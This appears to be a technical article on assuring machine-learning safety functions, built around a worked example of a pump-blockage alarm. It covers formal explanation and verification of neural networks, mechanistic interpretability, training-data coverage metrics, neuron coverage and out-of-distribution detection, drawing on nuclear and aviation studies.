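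People sometimes judge a model's output more accurately when they see less of how it works. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), people judged whether a program had correctly turned questions into database queries. Those shown the least about how it worked were the most accurate on both the easiest and the hardest questions, apparently because they saw a confidence score that was lower for harder questions.

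These findings matter most for operators, who must judge one output quickly. An operator might do better with a warning about unusual readings than with four curves on the screen. An assessor has more time, and their task is closer to what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did themselves. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed an apartment that would expose the error. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. However, their participants were laypeople working on one task, and none of these studies asked safety assessors to find planted faults in a plant model.

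### A clear model can still be wrong

Certifiers need separate evidence that people can read a model, that its curves describe the plant correctly, and that it fails rarely enough. Inspection can settle whether people can read it. For example, if the pump model adds 2 points for warm water, anyone can see that in the model.

The second claim needs evidence from outside the model. *NODE-GAM* warns that learned curves show association, not causation. The vibration curve might rise because blockages shake the pump, or because a technician fitted a more sensitive sensor shortly before the worst weed season. Engineers could distinguish these two explanations by restricting the flow on a test rig and measuring the vibration.

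The third claim can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose the engineers correct the pump model and confirm every curve on the rig, but the model then misses 6 of 50 new blockages. That 12 per cent miss rate is too high even for SIL 1. Every curve may still be physically right, because an early blockage can look just like the partly closed valve in the earlier example.

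## Can an explanation amount to a proof?

A feature-importance score guarantees nothing about the next alarm, so some researchers are trying to produce explanations that come with a guarantee. One approach uses logic to find a set of readings that determines the model's output regardless of the other readings. Another approach, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to find the parts inside a model that carry out a computation. A few researchers have used these findings to prove claims about a model's accuracy.

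### Readings that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any one value from the set would break the guarantee. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes a simple way to find one. A program starts with every input fixed at its actual value and releases the inputs one at a time. If releasing an input could change the output, the program fixes that input again. Otherwise, it leaves the input free.

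This can be done by hand for the additive pump model. In the version that still has its temperature curve, the earlier blockage in warm water scored +1.5, with 3 from flow, 1 from vibration, 0.5 from motor current and 2 from temperature, minus 5. The alarm goes off only when the score is above zero. This table lists the lowest possible scores, which occur when each released reading returns to a value that contributes nothing.

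| Reading tested | Readings free to vary | Lowest possible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet temperature | Temperature | −0.5 | Keep fixed |
| Motor current | Current | +1.0 | Release |
| Vibration | Current and vibration | 0 | Keep fixed |
| Flow | Current and flow | −2.0 | Keep fixed |

The explanation therefore consists of flow, vibration and inlet temperature. If the program had tried vibration before motor current, it would have released vibration and kept motor current. Inlet temperature appears in both explanations, so the calculation proves that this alarm depends on warm water, the fault the engineer found earlier by reading the curves.

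Because the order of the checks matters, an assessor should ask for several explanations of the same alarm. Finding one explanation takes one check per input, but finding the one with the fewest inputs is much harder because the number of checks can grow exponentially.

### How a solver checks a neural network

In the additive model, the lowest score is just the sum of the lowest contributions. Inputs to a neural network interact, so the program needs a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of equations and conditions. Most neurons in these studies add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Ignatiev and colleagues describe each one with two extra quantities, y and s:

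w·x + b = y − s, where y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and at least one of them is zero

Here w·x + b is the weighted total and y is the neuron's output. The solver looks for an input that keeps the fixed readings, satisfies every equation and changes the model's output. If no such input exists, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, the solver returns one, which the assessor can test.

Each neuron is either on or off, so 20 neurons have about a million on-off combinations and 300 have more than 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the running time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. The networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained had one layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, finding one explanation took about 53 seconds on average, and the explanation contained 64 per cent of the pixels,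 which makes it hard for a person to read.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) handled larger networks by letting the released inputs change only slightly. When each released pixel could change by up to 5 per cent, an explanation of a digit contained 181 pixels on average and took about three minutes to compute. With a faster verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", in which case the program has to keep the input fixed, explanations grew to 331 pixels, but the guarantee still held.

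The range over which the solver may vary each input needs careful thought, because a narrow range can hide an input that matters. In the pump model, the temperature curve is flat above 20 °C. If the water is at 24 °C and the solver lets it vary by only 2 degrees, the variation cannot affect the alarm, and temperature drops out of the explanation. The proof is correct, but an assessor who saw only that result would have no indication that the alarm fails in winter.

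### How large a network can these methods explain?

The fastest recent methods give up some precision. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact network with straight-line limits on its outputs that are quick to calculate. It then adds up the most harm that a group of inputs could do and releases the whole group if the total is safe. Testing each input separately would not justify releasing the group. In the pump example, either vibration or motor current can be released alone, but releasing both can silence the alarm.

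For a network that recognises traffic signs, this method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels in the average explanation. VeriX+, the improved version of VeriX from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), took 185 seconds and left 338. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by merging neurons that behave alike and proving the explanation on the smaller network.

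Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for ResNet-2B, a small image classifier used in verification competitions. They consider exact methods alone intractable for such a network. A pump model with four signals and a few dozen neurons is well within the limits of formal explanation methods as of 2026, which ResNet-2B was near.

### Proving a stated property

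Finding an abductive explanation is one use of neural-network verification. A verifier takes a region of inputs, Ω, and a property, P, and tries to prove that the output f(x) satisfies P for every x in Ω. The region contains infinitely many inputs, and a proof covers all of them, including those between test cases.

Suppose the pump's engineers require the alarm to sound whenever flow is between 40 and 55 per cent and vibration is twice normal, at any temperature and motor current in the operational design domain. The original additive model breaks this rule at 40 per cent flow, where its flow curve contributes only 2. In cold water with normal current, the score is then 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, and a verifier would return those readings as a counterexample. If the developers hold the flow curve at 5 below 50 per cent flow, the lowest score in the region is 4.5 + 2 − 5 = +1.5, at 55 per cent flow,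 so the model follows the rule throughout the region.

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a table of more than 2 gigabytes that scored the possible advice for each encounter, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They proved this for most of the networks. They also found an input that violated another property, and some checks timed out even though each network had only 300 neurons.

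People could write these properties because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds, and they already knew which advice was safe. Image recognition has no such specification, so developers usually verify that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount. That property doesn't require the label to be right. Wu and colleagues note that their program explains an output whether or not the output is correct, so it can prove that a wrong answer is stable.

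A proof can also cover less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues explained a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline from a camera image of 27 by 54 pixels. Their guarantee holds only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values. A change in daylight would alter those pixels too, so the guarantee does not establish their suggestion that the estimate would stay acceptable through modest changes in brightness caused by the weather. To prove that, someone would have to state the change in brightness as a property and verify it.

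Likewise, a proof about pump flow below 55 per cent gives no protection against a blockage that causes damage at 75 per cent, or against a faulty flow sensor. The assessor also needs evidence that the verifier, which is also a program, is correct, and that rounding in the plant's computer doesn't invalidate a proof based on exact arithmetic.

### Turning an understanding of the weights into an accuracy bound

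Mechanistic interpretability examines a model's internal workings. Suppose a neural-network version of the pump alarm has an internal unit whose activation, or numerical output, rises when flow falls and vibration grows. The alarm may not use this unit. To check, an engineer can replace the unit's activation during a blockage with its value from normal running. If the alarm stops, the unit matters for that alarm.

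Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and used such an understanding to prove how accurate a model is. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can test all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, and doing so gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation.

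They found that the models give larger numbers more attention, meaning more weight when they combine the inputs. Attention is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the model then copies the number with the most attention. Because attention works by weighted averaging, a proof can skip many inputs and check only simpler sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on every simpler sequence that can be made from an input's numbers while keeping the same largest and last numbers, it is also right on that input.

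Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. A proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. The table gives averages over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values still needed to describe a model's behaviour once the explanation is taken as true.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
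| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Same, with cruder estimates of sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

If each wrong answer were a failed demand, the true error rate of 0.08 per cent would be in the SIL 3 band. The second proof guarantees an error rate of no more than 4.7 per cent, which is only SIL 1, and the third proof's bound is too loose for any SIL. The models are equally good in every row, and the looser bounds reflect what the researchers could not explain without more computation.

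According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is that small errors add up. If an explanation leaves ten independent errors of about 0.1 each, they would usually partly cancel and total about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine must allow for 1.0. In one of the researchers' attempts, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect there may often be no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

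Still, this explanation yields a failure probability, which importance scores and readable curves do not. The conditions were favourable, because every input was equally likely and the right answer was never in doubt. The task was to pick the largest of four numbers, which one line of ordinary code can do. The method can handle other input frequencies, but for the pump somebody would have to supply them and specify whether each combination of readings means there is a blockage.

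The bounds may be more useful for judging explanations. When an explanation was closer to what the model computed, the proof tended to give a tighter bound for the same amount of calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

### Circuits that hold only where researchers looked

A circuit is a group of a network's internal parts that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking that the output hardly changes on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) asked whether circuits found this way also match the full network's output on inputs close to the sample. Their verifier runs the full network and the circuit side by side and tries to prove that the two outputs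 stay within a set tolerance for every input in a small region.

Most circuits found by sampling failed. The share that held was 46.5 per cent for a network that classifies everyday objects, 27.6 per cent for traffic signs, 19.2 per cent for handwritten digits and 9.5 per cent for aircraft taxiing. When each step of the search required a proof, every circuit held, and the circuits were only slightly larger. For the everyday objects, however, the search took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

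A circuit proved faithful may not be the only faithful one. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with six parts in which one part alone reproduces the full output, as do two others together. So an assessor who learns that one circuit is enough to raise the pump alarm shouldn't conclude that the other parts are irrelevant. A faithful circuit will also miss any blockage that the network misses.

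Verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art models, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge, so explanations of large language models rely on experiments and human judgement. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their method of tracing a model's internal steps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it worked, the method captured only part of the model's computation.

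The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a negative result about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often name. These features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, and the team made further work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A probe can be a useful detector, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches its answer.

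### A language model trained on reactor documents

Lee (2025) applied these ideas to nuclear power in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*. Lee adapted a small Google model, Gemma-3-1b-it, to answer questions about boiling-water reactors. Another language model wrote 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents. Lee used 80 per cent of them for training and the rest for evaluation.

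Lee then compared the average activations in the model's final processing layer before and after this training, and picked the six neurons that had changed most. Five had become more active and one less active. To test whether they mattered, Lee set their values to zero, first one at a time and then all together, and had the model answer the evaluation questions again.

The score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences in an answer also appear in a reference answer. Training raised the average from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139, a statistically significant drop. Silencing one neuron at a time had smaller effects, and in one case raised the score to 0.152.

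So without the six neurons, the model keeps about 91 per cent of its improvement from training. Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers rather than knowledge of reactors, because the average answer shrank from 71 words to 23 and BLEU penalises padding.

Lee concludes that the neurons form a circuit that carries expert knowledge, but the experiment is too weak to show this. Lee used the same questions to choose the neurons and to test them, and did not report what happens when six randomly chosen neurons are silenced. If random neurons lowered the score by a similar amount, these six would not be special. A larger effect from silencing all six would not show that they work together either, because six small separate effects could add up.

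Lee assigns roles to individual neurons based on a few answers. For example, Lee calls one the "procedural logic neuron" because silencing it produced a nonsensical answer about when to switch from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would take many questions about procedures, and others on unrelated subjects for comparison.

Lee presents the work as a pathway to "nuclear-grade" assurance. Engineers would record the normal activity of important circuits during qualification, and operators would later watch for deviations. Such monitoring would need unusual activity to predict wrong answers, but the study does not show that it does. The study also does not measure wrong answers. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not check facts, and an answer with "open the valve" in place of "close the valve" could lose very little of its score.

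The study gives a procedure that others can repeat, with public code. To support a qualification claim, a follow-up would need to choose the neurons using one set of questions and test them on another, compare them with random neurons, and have reactor engineers mark the answers. It would also need a claim to test, such as a limit on how often the model gives a wrong instruction about a safety system.

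## How is the coverage of training data measured?

Explanations and proofs describe the trained model, but they don't show whether the training data contained everything the model needed to learn, such as what a blockage looks like in cold water. Engineers can check this before training by comparing the data with the operational design domain.

### Describing the operating conditions

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for writing an operational design domain. This description must give the range and distribution of every operating parameter, because developers will use it to judge whether their data are complete and representative. The term can cause confusion because EASA uses it for the machine-learning component and calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain",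 while the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system.

For the pump alarm, the list begins with the four signals and their ranges. It should also record how the signals depend on each other, since low flow with high motor current, for example, would be unusual on a centrifugal pump. Some conditions that the model never reads also affect the signals, such as pump wear or the kind of debris in the water. Adelard adds that the data must cover accident conditions and failures of other components, including sensors, and allow for sensor noise and drift. The pump's domain assumes four working sensors, so something other than the model would have to detect a broken one.

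Simply comparing the description of a system's inputs with the data can expose a problem. EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to study how developers could justify machine learning in aviation. Its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes the inputs to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The report lists distances of up to 60,760 feet and speeds for the aircraft itself starting at 100 feet per second. But the data the consortium analysed include distances of up to 185,318 feet and speeds starting at 50 feet per second. An assessor would need to know which figures are right before relying on any measure of coverage.

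### Completeness, representativeness, variety and label quality

A complete data set contains every condition in the domain, and a representative one contains each condition as often as it occurs in operation.

Variety is the number of distinct examples in the data. If the plant logs one reading per second and has had three half-hour blockages, it has 5,400 blockage records but only three blockages. Label quality is the share of labels that are correct, and it limits what a test can show. If 2 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors 2 per cent of the time. That test could not support a claim that the alarm misses only one blockage in a thousand.

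Completeness and representativeness conflict when the events that matter most are rare. Suppose the pump line blocks 50 times a year, and 1 per cent of blockages happen in cold water. The plant would record one cold-water blockage every two years, so it would need 200 years to collect a hundred. The developers could instead create cold-water blockages on a test rig, but these would then be more common in the training data than in the plant. Adelard accepts this kind of mismatch, and gives the example of a leak detector trained on data with more leaks than the plant would normally have. The MLEAP Consortium also considers the trade-off necessary, because a model cannot learn rare cases properly from very few examples.

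However, the extra cases distort any overall error rate. The earlier pump model missed 20 per cent of cold-water blockages but only about 0.3 per cent of all blockages in operation. On a test set with a hundred cold-water blockages and a hundred others, it would miss about 10 per cent. Developers should report the two results separately and calculate the overall rate by weighting them by how often each kind of blockage happens in operation.

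Adelard proposes that developers justify a data set under three principles, which engineers already apply when they use past operating experience as safety evidence:

- Relevance: the data must suit the intended application. Records from a similar pump at another plant would need an argument that the difference doesn't matter.
- Integrity: the data must be trustworthy. Wrong labels or missing features cast doubt on every claim that relies on them.
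- Sufficiency and completeness: there must be enough data to train and test the model, over the whole region in which it is meant to work.

Adelard doesn't expect any data set to meet these principles perfectly, and it recommends more research on how to apply them to machine learning.

### Ranges and combinations

The simplest measure of coverage compares the range of the data with the range in the domain:

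range coverage = (highest recorded value − lowest recorded value) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The pump's inlet water may be between 4 and 28 °C. If the records go from 6 to 27 °C, range coverage is 21/24, or 87.5 per cent. Coverage would still be 87.5 per cent even if there were no records between 10 and 20 °C. Dividing the range into bands and counting the bands with data would reveal that gap.

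Checking bands for one signal at a time does not show which combinations of values the data covers. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft white paper from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a simulated vehicle that drives in snow under cloudy skies and on dry roads in sunshine. The vehicle has encountered every value of both conditions, but never snow in sunshine.

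Combinatorial coverage counts such combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it for combinations of t features as:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Dᵗ is the set of combinations that appear in the data set D, Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations, and the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set.

Suppose the pump's developers divide each of the four signals into five bands. They have five records, the first with every signal in its lowest band, the second with every signal in its second band, and so on. The table shows how much these records cover and how much 25 well-chosen records could cover.

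| What the developers count | Possible | Covered by 5 records | Covered by 25 well-chosen records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |
| Pairs | 150 | 30 (20%) | 150 (100%) |
| Triples | 500 | 20 (4%) | 100 (20%) |
| All four signals | 625 | 5 (0.8%) | 25 (4%) |

A developer could therefore truthfully report 100, 20, 4 or 0.8 per cent coverage for the same five records. A coverage figure means little unless the developer also reports the bands and the value of t.

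Kuhn and colleagues developed these measures for testing ordinary software, where studies have found that one or two input parameters cause most failures. That finding is a good reason to test pairs of parameters in conventional programs, but it may not hold for a trained model, in which most weights respond to most inputs.

The measures have revealed gaps in tests that engineers chose by judgement. Kuhn and colleagues report that a set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software did not cover every pair. Engineers' hand-written tests for the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered an average of 78.6 per cent of pairs, 57 per cent of triples and 13 per cent of six-way combinations.

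An average can also hide a badly covered pair of signals. Another of their examples has four on-off inputs, and the tests cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79 per cent. Two of the six pairs of inputs have full coverage, but one has only 50 per cent. For the pump, an assessor should ask for the lowest figure as well as the average, because the worst-covered pair might be temperature and flow.

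### Which combinations should count?

Critics of combinatorial coverage object that most possible combinations never occur naturally. If the pump's engineers show that 50 of the 150 pairs are physically impossible, the five records' coverage rises from 30 of 150 pairs (20 per cent) to 30 of 100 (30 per cent) without any new data. The engineers should have to justify each exclusion, because a broken sensor can produce readings that are impossible on a healthy pump.

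*Systematic Training and Testing* defends the measure against such criticism. The paper calculates coverage from simple features of the inputs and outputs, so a data supplier can measure it without access to the model. Including the outputs would help with the pump. If the developers treat the label as a fifth feature, with the values "normal" and "blocking", there are 40 more pairs to cover. One of these, "coldest water, blocking", will be missing if the records contain no winter blockage, even if normal running fills every temperature band.

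Combinatorial coverage records whether a combination appears in the data but not how often, so one example of a blockage with cold water covers that pair as fully as a hundred would. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* lists later NIST work that also measures how often combinations occur.

### Comparing two data sets

Sometimes the developers don't have a full list of valid combinations, but do have data from the place where the model will work. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for comparing two data sets directly. *Systematic Training and Testing* gives it as:

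SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

S is the training data and T is the new data. The numerator is the number of combinations in the new data that are not in the training data. The result is 0 if the training data included every combination in the new data, and 1 if it included none of them.

Suppose the pump's training records contain 120 pairs, and records from a second plant contain 60, of which 45 also appear in the training records. The result is 15/60, or 0.25, so a quarter of the second plant's pairs are missing from the training records. Comparing the data sets in the opposite direction gives 75/120, or about 0.63, which is the share of training pairs missing from the second plant's records. An assessor who wants to know whether the model can be used at the second plant needs the first figure.

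Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure with transfer learning, in which developers apply a model trained on one data set to another. In principle, a model should keep more of its accuracy when the new data contain fewer unfamiliar combinations. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that they found a data set with greater coverage led to a better model. This finding supports using coverage to decide what data to collect, but it does not show how to convert a result of 0.25 into an error rate. Larger data sets also tend to cover more combinations, so a fair comparison has to keep the number of records the same.

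Later work has tried to make the measure better at predicting mistakes. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) uses metric learning, which transforms the inputs so that examples with different labels lie further apart. This is a drawback for a nuclear assessor because the transformed quantities may no longer correspond to flow or temperature, so engineers can't easily compare them with the operational design domain.

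### Measures that don't need bands

Two readings just either side of a band's edge count as different, while two at opposite ends of the same band count as equal. Measures based on distance avoid this. The distance from a new input x to the nearest training record is:

d(x) = min over records z of √( Σ ((xⱼ − zⱼ) / rⱼ)² )

The sum runs over the features, and rⱼ is the width of feature j's allowed range. Dividing by rⱼ puts degrees and percentages on the same scale.

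Suppose a blockage happens at 60 per cent flow in water at 6 °C. The nearest training record, at 61 per cent flow and 6.5 °C, is at a distance of only 0.03, but it shows normal running with a partly closed valve. The nearest recorded blockage, at 63 per cent flow and 18 °C, is at a distance of 0.50. Developers should therefore measure the distance to each kind of record separately. They should also justify the scale, since a larger rⱼ for temperature would reduce these distances and make the cold-water blockage seem better covered by the training data.

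Distance to the nearest record doesn't distinguish one stray reading from a thousand good ones. Density does, by adding up the contributions of all n records:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − zᵢ)

K is a function that is large for nearby records and close to zero for distant ones. A wide K hides gaps in the data, and a narrow one makes most of the domain look empty, so developers should report the width along with the result.

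The convex hull is the smallest region that contains every record and every straight line between two records. An input x is inside it if some weighted average of the records equals x:

x = Σ λᵢzᵢ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

Suppose the pump's records fall into three groups: normal running at 5 °C, normal running at 25 °C and blockages at 25 °C. On a chart of temperature against flow, these groups form the corners of a triangle. A blockage at 5 °C would be the fourth corner of a rectangle, so it is outside the hull, even though the records include both that temperature and that flow. But the hull includes the middle of the triangle, where there may be no records.

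The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, measures variety. It starts from a table K of similarities between every pair of records, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The score is:

VS = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which summarise how the records group together. The result behaves like a count of distinct records, so a hundred identical records score 1 and a hundred completely different ones score 100.

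This score can also change very little when the most important record is removed. If 99 pump records are identical normal readings and one is a completely different winter blockage, the score is about 1.06. Deleting the blockage record lowers the score only to 1, although the data set no longer has any example of the event the alarm is meant to detect.

### What the MLEAP project found

The MLEAP Consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory and the software company Numalis. It tried several methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu).

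None of the methods directly measured completeness or representativeness. Most were developed for other purposes, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. The methods that the consortium tried on numerical representations of speech gave no useful results. The consortium still called the overall results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods.

One trial on ACAS Xu shows why expert interpretation matters. The consortium set risk bands arbitrarily for the experiment, divided about 94 million table entries among them, and compared how many fell into each.

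| Risk band | Time until vertical separation is lost | Share of data | Distance between aircraft | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0–10 s | 40% | 0–500 ft | 2.56% |
| High | 11–20 s | 10% | 501–1,000 ft | 2.56% |
| Average | 21–40 s | 10% | 1,001–2,000 ft | 0% |
| Safe | Over 40 s | 40% | Over 2,000 ft | 94.87% |

The consortium rated the data inadequate on both measures. It attributed the distance result to a "glaring error in the execution of the method", because such a bias was unlikely in these data. It also declined to move the bands to fit the data, since experts are supposed to set them from their knowledge of the task. This was right, because developers who adjust the bands after seeing the data can make almost any data set look balanced.

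The shares may reflect how the designers spaced the entries in a table rather than how often aircraft come close to each other. The time shares are exact multiples of one tenth and the distance shares are exact multiples of one thirty-ninth, as they would be if the table had ten time values and 39 distances. The gap between 1,001 and 2,000 feet may still deserve attention, but as a question about completeness.

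The speech data illustrate the conflict between the two properties. Women spoke in 25 per cent of the 75,836 recordings, but make up 4.9 per cent of pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians. The data therefore counted as unrepresentative under the consortium's method. Matching women's share of these jobs would leave about 3,700 of their 19,219 recordings, and the system might then transcribe women's instructions less accurately. The consortium could not find figures on accents to compare the data with.

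The lack of this comparison is a basic obstacle. The consortium observes that developers can't objectively estimate either property without knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data should describe. If a plant has had three blockages, they don't know this for blockages there. The consortium recommends that developers use the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, and the trained model's errors to find where the data are still weak. The consortium's findings are not binding, but EASA expects them to support its rulemaking, according to its notice on the project, *Artificial Intelligence*.

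### What coverage figures leave out

Developers can measure coverage only for parameters they have listed. Suppose the pump data cover all 625 combinations of the four signals and include blockages in every combination where one is physically possible, but weed caused all of those blockages. A swarm of jellyfish might block the intake much faster. The readings could then pass through the same bands in an order that does not appear in the data, and the coverage figure would not reflect this gap.

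Images and text have no natural list of parameters. The brightness of one pixel has no fixed meaning, so dividing each pixel's range into bands would be useless. Developers can describe each image by conditions such as weather, lighting and camera angle, but then they measure coverage of only those conditions. They can also use the numbers that another neural network produces for each image, but two images with nearly the same numbers will count as the same, even if they differ in a way that matters to safety.

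Distances and hulls become less useful as the number of input variables grows. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about a hundred dimensions, new inputs almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a result that, for independent, normally distributed inputs, the number of training records must grow roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions, for a new input to be likely to lie inside the hull. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion records.

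The pump model that reads a full minute of each signal has 240 inputs, so the same formula would give about 5 × 10³³ records. But readings one second apart are so similar that the data vary in far fewer than 240 independent ways. Balestriero and colleagues also point out that image classifiers work well on new images outside the hull, so a model can still handle an input outside the hull correctly. For models with many inputs, a hull test gives an assessor almost no information. It remains a reasonable check for the version with four inputs.

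### Simulated data

A developer who lacks data can simulate them. A pump simulator could generate records for all 625 combinations overnight, including severe blockages that nobody would deliberately cause in a real pump. Coverage would reach 100 per cent, because simulated and real records count equally.

A model trained on simulated records would learn the simulator's mistakes along with its physics. Suppose the simulator assumes that vibration rises steadily as weed builds up at a pump's intake, but on the real pump vibration stays normal until the intake is nearly closed. The model may rely on vibration as an early sign and detect the blockage too late. It will still pass a test on records from the same simulator, because they contain the same mistake.

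According to Adelard, data from the plant itself give the most confidence but include few faults, the conditions in which a safety function matters most. Commercial and open-source data sets are larger and more varied, but they probably contain conditions in different proportions from the plant. Even detailed simulations are simplified, and nobody can predict well how small inaccuracies in the data will affect the trained model. Adelard therefore thinks it will be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, although simulation may fill known gaps in other data.

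For the pump, the developers should report coverage separately for real and simulated records. They should also simulate the blockages the plant has already recorded and compare the simulated readings with the real ones. Good agreement on three summer blockages would be some evidence that the simulator is accurate, but weaker evidence that its winter results are.

### Neuron coverage

The measures so far apply to the data. Neuron coverage applies to what happens inside a particular network when it processes them. Pei and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a chosen threshold:

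neuron coverage = (number of neurons activated by at least one input) / (total number of neurons)

If a test set activates 36 of the 40 neurons in a pump model, neuron coverage is 90 per cent. Testers measure this because the other four neurons might contain faulty behaviour that nobody has tested. But a neuron's response to one input doesn't show how it will act in combination with other neurons, and coverage is the same whether or not the network's answers were right.

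In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether increasing neuron coverage produces better tests. They modified programs that search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, so that the programs also tried to activate more neurons. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular outputs. An assessor should therefore not treat high neuron coverage as evidence that the tests were thorough.

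The experiment was about generating new tests, so neuron coverage might still be useful for judging tests that engineers chose for other reasons. Evidence for this would have to show that, among test sets of the same size, those with higher coverage find more faults.

Other researchers have replaced the measure with a more informative one. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how different the network's internal activity for a new input is from its activity during training. One version estimates the density of the training activity around the new input, and treats low density as high surprise. Another compares two distances:

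surprise = a / b

The surprise of a new input is a divided by b, where a is the distance from the new input's activity to that of the nearest training record in the class the network has chosen. The distance b runs from that training record to the nearest record in any other class. Suppose the pump model calls a reading "normal". If a is 0.6 and b is 1.2, the surprise is 0.5. If a were 1.5, the surprise would be 1.25, and the reading would be further from the nearest "normal" record than that record is from the nearest blockage record.

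Developers can divide the range of surprise into bands and check that their tests include inputs from each. Kim and colleagues found that adding inputs with varied levels of surprise to the training data could make networks more accurate on adversarial inputs. The score also helps developers choose which new records to label first. However, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared ways of making that choice and found that simple measures of the network's uncertainty did better than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy.

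A surprise score depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. If an early blockage produces the same internal activity as a partly closed valve, the blockage will get a low surprise score, and the model will miss it without any sign that the data were inadequate.

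## What happens outside the training data, and can the system notice?

Training data that cover the pump's operating conditions when the regulator approves the alarm may not cover them five years later. Sensors drift, the impeller (the rotating part that moves the water) wears, and blockages arise from causes nobody listed. In their study of pumps at US nuclear plants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) warn that old records may no longer reflect current conditions as summers get warmer.

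Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a more ordinary cause, where one piece of software works in Celsius and the rest of the system in Fahrenheit. Inlet water at 20 °C might then reach the pump model as 68. A simple limit would catch this, because the operational design domain ends at 28 °C. But a model can also fail inside its domain, because the training data had too few examples of a condition or because the model did not learn from the examples it had. An out-of-distribution input, one that the training data would not lead us to expect, can therefore be within every stated limit.

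### What can change

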